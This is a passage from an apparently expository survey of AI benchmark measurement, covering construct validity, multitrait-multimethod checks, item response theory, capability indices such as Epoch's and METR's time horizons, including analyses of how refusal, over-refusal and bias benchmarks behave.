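Using ten times as many tasks would reduce the new margin from 9.3 points to 8.0, while averaging over six scaffolds would reduce it to 6.9. Messing recommends making such comparisons in a small pilot study before spending the main budget. On AILuminate, he projected that using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Adding more prompts and repeating every judgement would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

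Whether a source of error belongs in the budget depends on the claim. A company that will use the agent with only one scaffold should leave out the scaffold row, which lowers the margin to 6.3 points. The rows may also overlap, since a scaffold often determines how much computing an agent uses. If they do, the formula counts some of the error twice.

The unknown rows are a more serious problem. Leaving them blank treats them as zero, and there is no reason to expect contamination and weak elicitation to cancel out. An evaluator could put rough limits on them, for example by comparing scores on old and newly written tasks. Otherwise it seems more honest to attach conditions to the result, such as "76.5 ± 9 points, if the agent had not seen the tasks and behaves the same in use".

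### Why there is no standard weight

A kitchen scale that reads 1,004 grams for a 1,000-gram standard weight is easy to correct because a traceable chain of comparisons has already established the weight's mass. To calibrate a reasoning benchmark this way, an evaluator would need a reference system whose reasoning ability was already known, with a stated uncertainty, from something other than the benchmark. The reference system would also have to stay the same over time, and the benchmark would have to respond to it as it does to other systems.

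A language model with downloadable weights is an imperfect candidate, although anyone can keep an exact copy. Its readings can still vary. Messing cites a study in which differences in computing infrastructure gave accuracies with standard deviations of up to nine points, even though the models always chose the most likely token. The larger difficulty is that nobody knows what value to assign to the model, because its score on a benchmark is just another reading.

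Evaluators could assign a value by convention, for example by declaring that a certain model has a reasoning ability of 100. The kilogram was defined this way until 2019, as the mass of a metal cylinder kept near Paris. Two reasoning tests would then give that model the same score, but they could still give different scores to every other model. Good balances that give the same reading for the cylinder also give the same reading for a bag of flour because they all respond to mass, but nobody has shown that reasoning tests all respond to the same property.

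A reference set of tasks has different weaknesses. A task's difficulty depends either on which systems attempt it or on a rubric whose levels nobody has measured. Published tasks can leak into training data, so using the standard can change it. If the tasks stay private, other laboratories can't check their own instruments against them. Developers also revise their tasks. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* describes an update that cut the set from 74 tasks to 66 and revised 20. According to Terminal-Bench, the update fixed tasks, dropped ones that had become too easy, and "calibrated" the time, processors and memory for each task. This narrower kind of calibration meant running tasks with ample resources and choosing limits that did not affect the results. It reduces a known error but doesn't relate the score to a reference. To link scores from the two versions, someone would have to run the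 same systems on both.

Laboratories can still check their instruments against each other. NAAIMES advises evaluators to compare early results with scores published by the developer or others, and to investigate large differences. This can reveal that a provider is serving a degraded version of a model, such as one whose weights are stored less precisely to save memory. Matching scores don't rule out errors that the laboratories share, such as a faulty answer key.

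Some parts of an evaluation are more reliable than others. Energy readings can be traced through calibrations to a reference standard, and a proof checker can determine whether a formal proof is correct. An AI judge's scores can be traced only to human labels, which depend on a definition that somebody chose.

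## Does a benchmark measure what its name says?

Evaluators cannot check a reasoning benchmark against a model whose reasoning ability is already known, so they need another basis for claiming that it measures reasoning. Psychologists have the same difficulty with human abilities and have argued since the 1950s about what that basis should be. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, distinguishes three accounts of construct validity and asks which suits language models.

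The *nomological account* comes from a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. They held that a construct gets its meaning from a *nomological network*, the set of its expected relations to other constructs and to things people can observe. Reasoning ability, for example, should be reflected in performance on syllogisms and number sequences, correlate with working memory, and have little correlation with emotional intelligence. A reasoning test is valid if its scores fit this pattern.

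On the *inferential account*, which Samuel Messick set out in 1989 and Michael Kane later refined, validity is a property of the conclusions people draw from a score and the ways they use it. On the *causal account*, which Denny Borsboom and colleagues defended in 2004, a test is valid only if the property it is meant to measure exists and differences in that property cause differences in the scores. A thermometer meets this condition because warming it makes the column rise.

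### The case for each account

The inferential account lets an evaluator match the evidence to the claim. Using o1's 78% on GPQA to predict its score on similar questions requires a fair sample of questions and unchanged conditions. Claiming that models with higher GPQA scores do better in PhD qualifying exams requires evidence that the two are correlated across many models, but it doesn't require knowing what either test measures.

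The claim that o1 is good at scientific reasoning requires much more evidence. The parts of the test should relate to each other as the parts of scientific reasoning do, and the scores should agree with those from other reasoning tests without merely reflecting knowledge or memorization. A benchmark that doesn't meet these conditions can still support the narrower claims, which helps people who have to work with existing benchmarks.

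Freiesleben objects that this account makes validity too broad, since Messick also counted the ethical consequences of using a score. His main complaint is that it does little to help work out what reasoning is. Kane himself accepted that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a nomological network to support them.

The causal account explains why a correlation may not be enough to show that a test measures a property. Height and weight correlate across people, but measuring someone's height does not measure their weight, because gaining weight doesn't change their height. But the account is a poor fit for composites such as the Apgar score, because no single property has to cause all their components.

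Freiesleben objects that nobody knows what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning, as opposed to behaving as if it did. Interpretability researchers have found mechanisms for narrow abilities, such as recalling facts about Paris or adding numbers, but not for reasoning as a whole. Defenders of the causal account could reply that people should then stop ascribing capabilities to models. Freiesleben finds this too restrictive because the language of capabilities helps people describe and predict what models do. Defenders could also identify a capability with behaviour. But success at one task does not cause success at another, so only correlations would remain, and the nomological account already uses those.

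This objection does not rule out causal tests, such as changing the numbers in a problem, because these tests require no view on what the model possesses.

Freiesleben prefers the nomological account because it gives a construct meaning without requiring the construct to exist inside the model. Borsboom objects that few psychological terms have a network rich enough to single them out. Freiesleben answers that psychologists struggle to give the same people dozens of tests, while AI researchers can easily do this with models. Borsboom also objects that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." Freiesleben replies that real causes would produce correlations, so fitting the network is at least a necessary condition. If no such causes exist, a good fit still partly justifies using the human vocabulary.

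In practice, he wants researchers to draw the network before they write any questions. They would then build a benchmark for each narrow task, such as continuing a sequence, and check that its items are representative and that it agrees with independent benchmarks of the same task. If people use the scores to choose a system for real work, such as filling in tax forms, the scores should also predict success at that work. The researchers would then take a weighted average of the task scores as the reasoning score and compare it with scores for other capabilities.

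Suppose a model does very well on reasoning and very badly on working memory, contrary to the network's prediction. Either benchmark could be at fault, or the network could be wrong. A failed prediction counts against a whole set of assumptions without showing which one is false, which philosophers call the Duhem–Quine problem. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first because the methods for validating them are still immature.

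He proposes starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning in the middle and a general factor at the top. Kearns (2025), in the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, thinks it is a mistake to apply a whole theory of human cognition to language models. Kearns says Ilić and Gignac tried to sort the benchmark results of 591 models into the theory's abilities. They could not get an acceptable fit and settled for a general factor plus one that mixed reading and writing with specialist knowledge. The human theory is still a sensible first hypothesis, since most people will understand "reasoning" in its human sense, but a failure like this should count against the network as well as the benchmarks.

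### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Tests of different constructs can correlate because they use the same method. For example, some models may be good at eliminating wrong options in multiple-choice questions, whatever the subject. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring every construct by every method and putting all the correlations in one table, the *multitrait-multimethod matrix*. The table helps researchers check for *convergent validity*, which is agreement between measures of the same construct, and *discriminant validity*, which is low correlation between measures of different constructs.

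The invented correlations below are for four tests that many models have taken.

| | Reasoning, multiple choice | Knowledge, multiple choice | Reasoning, written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, multiple choice | 0.70 | | |
| Reasoning, written | 0.52 | 0.34 | |
| Knowledge, written | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.66 |

The two reasoning tests correlate at 0.52 and the two knowledge tests at 0.56, so there is some convergence. Their average of 0.54 is well above the 0.32 average for pairs that share neither construct nor format. But reasoning and knowledge tests in the same format correlate even more strongly, at 0.68 on average. Sharing a format therefore raises the average correlation by 0.36, compared with 0.22 for sharing a construct. An evaluator with only the multiple-choice tests would see a correlation of 0.70 and might conclude that reasoning and knowledge are nearly the same thing.

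### Fifty-six benchmarks and 53 models

Existing benchmarks don't form such a neat grid, because different people designed them for different purposes. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted Campbell and Fiske's checks to them. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks. Designers describe their aims in many different ways, so the researchers gave each benchmark a label for what it is supposed to measure, with four labels for capabilities (17 benchmarks) and seven for safety (39 benchmarks).

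They dropped four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median one. They dropped another four, leaving 48, because three models ranked in a different order than in HELM's published results, apparently due to answer formats. One of these four was bAbI. Its instructions called for a single-word answer, but 52 of the 1,000 sampled items required a two-step route, and 47 models got all 52 wrong.

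The researchers compared rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite and about 0 if they are unrelated. For 37 benchmarks with right-or-wrong items, they also fitted the one-parameter IRT model to each pair of benchmarks twice, first with a single trait per AI model and then with a separate trait for each benchmark. They held back a fifth of the results and measured how much the separate traits improved the AUROC of predictions for them. A gain near zero means that one trait is enough to predict results on both benchmarks.

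| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain from separate traits |
|---|---|
| Same capability label | 0.012 |
| Same safety label | 0.032 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Benchmarks with the same safety label often disagreed. Their average correlation was 0.29 lower than that of benchmarks with the same capability label, and many pairs labelled bias, refusal or safety detection had correlations near or below zero. Separate traits also helped more for safety than for capabilities, but all the gains are small. Their published confidence intervals are extremely narrow because they account only for the choice of items. Using another set of models or benchmarks could move the figures outside those intervals.

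Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. Apart from summarization, two benchmarks with different capability labels agreed as much, on average, as two with the same label. Separate traits were also no more necessary to explain scores on a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark than to explain scores on two reasoning benchmarks. If a model's knowledge scores are already known, its scores on these reasoning benchmarks therefore add little information specific to reasoning.

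Some safety benchmarks may partly measure capability. Those for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks for other safety concepts, though the average difference in correlation was only 0.04.

The results did separate refusal from over-refusal. A refusal benchmark rewards turning down harmful requests, while an over-refusal benchmark rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, with an average correlation of −0.42, and modeling separate traits helped most for this combination. Designers introduced over-refusal benchmarks to catch a failure that refusal benchmarks miss, and these results suggest that the newer benchmarks do catch it.

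It is less clear that refusal and over-refusal reflect two distinct traits. A single tendency towards caution would raise one score and lower the other. The shared-trait model can't represent this, because it assumes that a higher trait always means higher scores on both benchmarks. Desai and colleagues describe reversing scores to avoid this problem for privacy and unsafe behaviour, but not for refusal. A fairer comparison would reverse one of the two scores before fitting the shared-trait model. Even if one trait then explained both scores, evaluators would still need both benchmarks to distinguish a model that refuses only harmful requests from one that refuses everything.

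### Format against concept

The researchers also tested whether two benchmarks agree more when they are labelled with the same concept or when they share a scoring format. They used the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, in three formats: multiple choice, free answers checked against a key, and free answers scored by an AI judge. In a regression on both factors, the coefficient was 0.275 for shared format and 0.138 for shared concept. When they grouped the formats into only two categories, judged and not judged, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058.

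SGBench's multiple-choice version is supposed to measure refusal, but it ranked models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks than like the refusal benchmarks that use judges.

The regression is weaker evidence than its coefficients suggest, because format and concept overlap heavily in this sample. According to the paper's list of scoring rules, every judged benchmark in the comparison measures refusal, and the multiple-choice version of SGBench is the only refusal benchmark without a judge. "Both use a judge" therefore means almost the same as "both measure refusal". The researchers found nearly the same result when they replaced their default judge model with another. This rules out a quirk of that judge but does not separate format from concept. Separating them would require a sample closer to Campbell and Fiske's grid, for example one with judged reasoning benchmarks and more refusal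 benchmarks without judges.

Their comparison of bias benchmarks comes closer to such a grid, since several of the benchmarks report separate scores for gender and race. If the scores measure gender bias and racial bias, gender scores from two benchmarks should agree more than gender and race scores from the same benchmark. Instead, correlations within a benchmark were higher, by 0.72 on average. Desai and colleagues note that "gender bias" may not be a single coherent concept, so the gender scores of two benchmarks could differ for good reasons. Even so, a buyer can't assume that a model that does well on one test of gender bias will do well on another.

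### BBQ and the wrong label

BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, consists of questions about people in short passages. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is which of them is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't contain enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it misreads the passage.

Desai and colleagues tested whether BBQ's accuracy score is better labelled a measure of reasoning or of bias. They took its average correlation with reasoning benchmarks, ignoring signs, and subtracted its average correlation with the other bias benchmarks. The difference was 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23. This is a fair test because the hypothesis came from an earlier analysis of other data.

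They found a similar difference, 0.14, between knowledge and bias for DecodingTrust-Fair. In this benchmark, models predict whether a person earns over $50,000 from details such as age, education, race and gender, and the score compares predictions across groups. A model that knows more about actual inequality may predict larger gaps and so get a worse score. The evidence is weaker here because they chose the hypothesis after seeing the strong correlations with knowledge in the same data. They also checked the method on OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, which fitted its own label much better than any of the capability labels they tried.

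BBQ's accuracy score matters because developers rely on it. BBQ was the only bias benchmark that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6. BBQ also has a bias score, which depends on whether a model's errors follow the stereotype or go against it. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 ambiguous questions correctly. The first follows the stereotype in 10 of its 20 errors, and the second does so in 19 of 20. Their accuracy is the same, but only the second shows clear signs of bias. Reporting both scores would therefore help readers more than reporting accuracy alone.

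### Interpreting weak and strong agreement

Two good benchmarks may agree only weakly if they measure different parts of a broad concept, or if the concept is a composite. Desai and colleagues also chose the labels themselves, often from vague descriptions, so they may have grouped benchmarks that were designed to measure different things. They think a shared label is less likely to indicate a shared property in safety benchmarks, because safety can depend on the task, the user and the setting.

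Random error also weakens agreement. In classical test theory, the correlation that researchers expect to observe is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If two benchmarks measure traits with a true correlation of 0.9 but have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.49. An evaluator should therefore run each of two safety benchmarks twice on the same models and check how well its scores correlate across runs before concluding that the benchmarks measure different things.

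The IRT results need similar caution. Psychometricians developed standard IRT methods for human testing, and Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often don't meet the same conditions. Desai and colleagues cite this work and accept that their one-trait model does not suit every benchmark. They treat a poor fit as a reason to examine a benchmark more closely, not as proof that it is invalid.

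Strong agreement can also mislead. Among schoolchildren of all ages, shoe size correlates with reading skill because both increase with age, but most of the correlation disappears among children of the same age. Larger and better-trained models may likewise improve at reasoning and knowledge together, even if these are different capabilities. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for such a general factor.

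An invented example shows how much an adjustment could matter. Suppose reasoning and knowledge scores have a correlation of 0.80, and each has a correlation of 0.85 with model size. The correlation that remains after adjusting for size is:

(0.80 − 0.85 × 0.85) / (1 − 0.85²) = 0.0775 / 0.2775 ≈ 0.28

Two benchmarks that looked almost interchangeable would then have little in common beyond their relation to model size. Reasoning and knowledge don't separate in Desai and colleagues' data, but this is therefore better evidence about what current benchmark scores can distinguish than about whether the two capabilities differ.

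The findings do not depend on old models. Eight of the nine main results held in both halves of the sample when it was split at October 2024. The exception was OR-Bench, which still fitted its own label best, but with half as many models the interval included zero. The gap in agreement between capability and safety benchmarks was larger among the newer models (0.38 against 0.21).

### Putting model size into the model

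Kearns's thesis combines two earlier methods, factor models and *observational scaling laws*, and makes the adjustment for model size part of the statistical model. Kearns argues that factor models ignore size, so the "capabilities" they produce mostly reflect it. Observational scaling laws, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2024, predict performance from the combinations of scores that capture the most variation between models. They have no separate term for error, so a benchmark's formatting quirks can end up in the estimated capabilities.

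Kearns's *structured capabilities model* lets size influence capabilities, which in turn influence scores. With a single capability, it amounts to:

capability = w × log(number of parameters) + residual

transformed score = loading × capability + error

The transformation accounts for guessing and for the S-shaped relation between ability and success. If c is the score from blind guessing, a score s becomes log((s − c) / (1 − s)), up to a choice of scale. On a four-option test, a score of 70% becomes log(0.45 / 0.30), or about 0.41.

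Kearns used Hugging Face leaderboard data on 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, which fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of model size. In an ordinary five-factor model, a dominant factor accounted for 72% of the explained variation. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns interprets them roughly as simple counting and parsing, reasoning with a feel for meaning, and tracking changes over many steps. The thesis concludes that the dominant factor in the ordinary model was mainly a stand-in for model size.

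The results only partly support this conclusion. Size explained 47% of the variation in the dominant factor, so more than half came from something else, possibly better data or training. When Kearns transformed the scores but left out size, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. The dominant factor therefore seems to have split up mainly because of the transformation rather than size.

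Adding size improved the two measures of fit that penalize complexity, AIC and BIC, but made the absolute fit slightly worse. That improvement is unsurprising, since size helps predict scores, and it doesn't show that the model has identified the right capabilities.

In the best test, Kearns left out each task in turn, estimated capabilities from the other 18, and used the lower 80% of scores on the missing task to predict the top 20%. The structured model had an average squared error of 1.16, against 1.47 for observational scaling laws and 3.56 for size alone. It did better than observational scaling laws on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of the difference in average error came from one task, Temporal Sequences. Without it, the errors would be 0.89 for the structured model and 0.99 for observational scaling laws.

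Kearns calls the resulting capabilities "construct valid", at least as far as these tasks allow. That seems too strong, because Kearns named the factors only after seeing which tasks they affected. All the tasks were multiple choice, so the study could not separate capability from format, and none concerned safety. Kearns recommends that future work specify in advance which capability should affect which task and then test that structure, which is close to what Freiesleben asks for.

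### Looking inside a benchmark

Kearns used average scores, which can't reveal whether different questions in a benchmark measure different things. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, from September 2026, works with individual questions. It uses multidimensional IRT, whose usual form with two abilities is:

p = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b)

Suppose θ₁ is safety and θ₂ is reasoning, and a question about stereotypes has discriminations of 0.3 for safety and 1.5 for reasoning, with b = 0. A model with safety 1 and reasoning −1 has a 23% chance of answering correctly. A model with safety −1 and reasoning 1 has a 77% chance, so the less safe model will usually get the better "safety" score.

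Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, fitted its statistical model to the results of 100 language models on over 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks test reasoning, and the other ten come from Ai2's own suite of safety tests. The analysis did not use these categories, but it produced two main dimensions that matched safety and general reasoning. The same two dimensions appeared each time Ai2 repeated the analysis from scratch.

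Most benchmarks matched their labels, but BBQ was much more closely related to reasoning than to safety. Ai2 used a different method from Desai and colleagues, so the BBQ result is useful support for their finding. It also fits the BBQ items, many of which require a model to keep track of who did what.

WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers, was also more closely related to reasoning, but in the opposite direction. Models that reasoned better got worse scores, because giving the dangerous answer counts against a model. A model can get a good score either by not knowing the answers or by refusing to give them. In Desai and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 WMDP questions, and they counted each refusal as a wrong answer. A developer could not tell from the score alone whether the model lacks the knowledge or withholds it.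 If it withholds the knowledge, a user who found a way around the refusals might still get it.

In HarmBench, which tests compliance with harmful requests, ordinary requests and those with added context were closely related to safety, but requests to reproduce copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, were much less so. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) also finds that one dimension is not enough to explain HarmBench results, but cautions that this kind of exploratory model does not identify the constructs behind the additional dimensions. The names "safety" and "general reasoning" are likewise Ai2's interpretation of which questions go together.

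The choice of benchmarks also affects which dimensions an analysis finds. A collection of reasoning and safety tests is likely to produce a reasoning dimension and a safety dimension, and repeating the analysis on the same data can't show whether a different collection would produce others. This may explain why two findings about over-refusal appear to conflict. Ai2 found that WildJailbreak's harmful prompts were more closely associated with safety, while its harmless prompts, which test for over-refusal, were more closely associated with general reasoning. Desai and colleagues found that OR-Bench fitted over-refusal far better than reasoning. The two benchmarks may differ, but a model with only two main dimensions also can't represent over-refusal separately. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) studies a suite that includes over-refusal, truthfulness and harm in context, which makes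 such distinctions more likely to appear.

Ai2 does not regard a benchmark as flawed merely because its questions measure several things, but a single score makes improvements hard to interpret. When a model's HarmBench score improves, a developer can't tell whether the model has become better at refusing to write phishing emails or at withholding song lyrics. Publishing a separate score for each group of questions would show which, without new testing.

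## Can systems tested in different ways be compared on one scale?

Developers rarely report results on the same set of benchmarks, and a model from 2023 may share almost no benchmarks with one from 2026. Suppose system A scores 60% on one test and system B scores 40% on another. B could still be better if its test was much harder, but the percentages don't show whether it was.

Psychometricians put two tests on one scale by *linking* them through something they share. The tests can share test takers. If five systems take both tests and each has log-odds of success about 2 higher on the first, the second test is about 2 units harder, and an evaluator can adjust for that difference when comparing systems that took only one of the tests. The tests can also share *anchors*, which are items that appear in both and stay equally difficult. Tests with neither systems nor items in common need some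 outside standard, such as the demand-level rubrics of Zhou and colleagues.

### Thirty-eight benchmarks on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used common systems to link 38 benchmarks. The researchers work at Epoch AI and at Google DeepMind, which paid for the study. Their model is:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α determines how quickly the score rises with capability. This is the two-parameter IRT model with a whole benchmark in place of a single item.

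If two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, a system that scores 88% on the one with difficulty 0 has log-odds of about 2, so its capability is about 2. A system that scores 50% on the one with difficulty 2 also has a capability of 2, because a score of 50% means that capability equals difficulty. Although the systems have taken no test in common, the model assigns them the same capability and predicts that each would score about 88% on the easier benchmark and 50% on the harder one. The slope affects the capability estimate for any score except 50%. On the harder benchmark, a score of 88% implies a capability of about 4 if the slope is 1 but only about 3 if the slope is 2.

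Like other IRT scales, this one has no true zero, and its unit is arbitrary. Dividing every capability and difficulty by 10 while multiplying the slopes by 10 changes no prediction. Ho and colleagues set both the zero and the unit by convention, giving WinoGrande, a 2019 test of working out what a pronoun refers to, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 then has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Another choice of zero would change the ratio between them, so we can't conclude that GPT-5 is 1.7 times as capable. Within the model, the difference of 1.05 means that GPT-5's log-odds should be 1.05 higher than GPT-4's on any benchmark with a slope of 1.

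The data consist of 1,324 scores for 179 models, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark combinations. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Some scores come from Epoch AI's own tests, and others from outside sources that used different scaffolds for different models. Where a model had several results under different settings, the researchers took the highest, which probably favours frequently tested models.

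The statistical model's predictions had an average R² of 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40, which is a good fit for a model that uses one number per system. But its errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a system can work out where a photograph was taken, while several Gemini models did the reverse. The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is also hard to estimate, and the estimates are probably too high, because few systems have scored well on them yet.

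With a long series of capabilities, Ho and colleagues could study questions that no single benchmark covers:

- **Pace.** The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67.
- **Efficiency.** In three families of Llama models, capability rose by an average of 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute. Better algorithms added about 0.297 a year at fixed compute. Reaching a given capability therefore took e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times, less compute each year. But the estimates from individual families ranged from no improvement to a factor of 50.
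- **Acceleration.** The pace roughly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. In simulated data with no acceleration, the same method reported one 38% of the time on average, so this result needs support from elsewhere.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in using benchmark averages instead of individual questions. If someone splits a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, it counts twice in the fit, even though no system has answered any new questions. As a simplified example, suppose one benchmark implies a capability of 1 for a system and another implies 2. The average is 1.5, but splitting the second benchmark raises it to 1.67. The estimated capability therefore depends partly on how designers group questions into benchmarks. Fitting the model to individual answers would avoid this, but those answers are unpublished for many benchmarks.

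### Epoch's index in late 2026

Epoch AI now publishes a version of this scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combined 41 benchmarks in mid-2026, according to its *Overview*. Its *Methodology* describes a Bayesian version of the statistical model that gives each system a 90% interval. Epoch AI now fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. This partly meets the ADeLe Team's objection that such scales move with the population of systems, since the average system no longer determines the zero. The two anchor models have no uncertainty by construction, so every other system's interval describes its position relative to them.

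Lee put GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.1 was at 166, level with Gemini 4 Argon, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place. Epoch AI warns that scores on its index may shift slightly even for models with no new results, because it refits everything jointly. A lead of a point or two is therefore weak evidence that one system is better.

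Epoch AI also says that the scale is linear, so a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. In the model, a 10-point gain always adds the same amount to the log-odds on a given benchmark. It adds 0.8 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, and 2.1 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, on charting AI progress, objects that these equal intervals come from modelling assumptions, as they do for IQ. The objection is sound, because equal steps are partly a convention here, as they are on a Rasch scale.

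Other organisations can build the same kind of index on a different scale from Epoch AI's. Notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describe how Anthropic used the method with both internal and public benchmarks when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview. Two indices that use the same formula are comparable only if they have systems in common and their benchmarks reflect the same capability.

### When the same test works differently

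Linking assumes that a test relates to ability in the same way for everyone who takes it. This is *measurement invariance*, and for right-or-wrong items it means that:

P(right answer | ability, group) = P(right answer | ability)

Systems with the same ability should have the same chance of answering an item correctly, whichever group they belong to. If they don't, the item shows *differential item functioning*. For example, an item might have a difficulty of 0 for models trained mostly on English text and 1 for models trained mostly on Chinese text. Two systems with an ability of 1, one from each group, would have a 73% and a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The misses on SWE-bench and GeoBench suggest a similar effect for whole benchmarks, with systems grouped by developer.

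A lower score in one group doesn't by itself show that an item is unfair, because the group may be less able. Evaluators use anchor items to separate the two explanations. Suppose they fit separate scales for the English and German versions of a test, and the anchor items come out 0.5 units harder in German. They then subtract 0.5 from every German difficulty. An item that was 2 units harder in German is still 1.5 units harder after the correction, so something about that item changed in translation. But if translation had made every item harder by the same amount, evaluators couldn't detect it this way, and the systems would appear less able in German.

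In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested how far item properties carry over between translations. They ran 102 language models on 250 grade-school maths problems in each of 11 languages (MGSM), and 103 models on 400 knowledge questions in each of seven languages (Global MMLU). All the language models had under 20 billion parameters. They fitted one-, two- and three-parameter IRT models separately to each language and to each subject area of Global MMLU. The third IRT parameter is the chance that a very weak system gets the item right, mainly by guessing.

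They then used Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical, to measure how similarly the items ranked across languages. The table gives difficulty from the one-parameter model, discrimination from the two-parameter model and guessing from the three-parameter model.

| Item property | Maths problems | Knowledge questions, by subject |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.54 | 0.51 to 0.66 |
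| Guessing | 0.41 | 0.37 to 0.55 |
| Discrimination | 0.19 | 0.13 to 0.32 |

For the maths problems, a W of 0.54 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.50 between pairs of languages. German and Russian agreed fairly well (0.72), but French and Telugu hardly did (0.19). Unrelated rankings in 11 languages would give a W of about 0.09, so the discriminations barely carried over. Some maths problems kept almost the same difficulty rank in every language, while others moved by 90 places or more out of 250. Dhar and colleagues trace much of the instability to individual items like these rather than to whole languages.

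This rules out using an item's difficulty in English to estimate a system's ability in Telugu. Comparing one system's English ability with another's Telugu ability is riskier still. Ranking systems within one language is much safer. When Dhar and colleagues kept only half of the items, chosen with the one-parameter model, the systems' order had a median correlation of at least 0.97 with their order on the full test, even for systems not used to choose the items. With the three-parameter model, the median correlation fell to 0.69 on the knowledge questions. The extra parameters improve the fit to each language but also pick up more of what is peculiar to it. Item difficulties might be more stable for larger models, which read Telugu and Swahili better.

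*The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a question is equally difficult in every language, which these results call into question. It uses this assumption to place about 80 models and 13 languages on one Rasch scale. On culture-neutral questions, models were on average 0.79 units less able in the local language than in English. On questions about local culture, models did relatively better in the local language, and the researchers conclude that models can access cultural knowledge more easily in that language.

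However, they translated the neutral questions from English into the local language and the cultural questions from the local language into English. If translation always made a question 0.3 units harder, the local language would look 0.3 too weak on the neutral questions and 0.3 too strong on the cultural ones, creating an apparent advantage of 0.6 even if no real advantage existed. The advantages they report average between 0.68 and 0.95, depending on the language's resource level. Native speakers checked the translations into English, which makes a large translation effect less likely, but an explicit test for differential item functioning would be better evidence.

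### Human time as a unit

Few people have any sense of what a capability of 2.65 amounts to. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, introduced a more familiar unit in 2025. A system's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, at which it has a given chance of success, usually 50%. METR estimates it in four steps:

1. People with the relevant skills do a set of tasks, mostly in software, to establish how long each one takes.
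2. The AI system attempts the same tasks.
3. An analyst fits a logistic curve that relates success to the logarithm of human time.
4. The time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%.

With h for the horizon, t for a task's human time and β for the slope, the curve is:

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

A system with a horizon of two hours and a slope of 1 would succeed at 88% of half-hour tasks and 12% of eight-hour ones. This is an IRT model in which the time people take to complete a task determines its difficulty. We can therefore place a new task on the scale as soon as people have been timed on it, before any AI system has tried it.

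A system with twice the time horizon of another can do tasks that are twice as long, but that doesn't mean it has twice the capability. Time is a ratio scale, so a four-hour task is twice as long as a two-hour task. The ratio applies to the tasks and doesn't carry over to the systems, because nobody can combine two systems with two-hour horizons into one with a four-hour horizon.

Even the ratio between two horizons can depend on the success rate the evaluator chooses. Suppose system A has a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.5, and system B has a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 1. At a success rate of 80%, A's horizon is about 35 minutes and B's is about 46, so the ratio of A's horizon to B's falls from 2 to about 0.76. The ratio stays the same at every success rate only if the slopes are equal.

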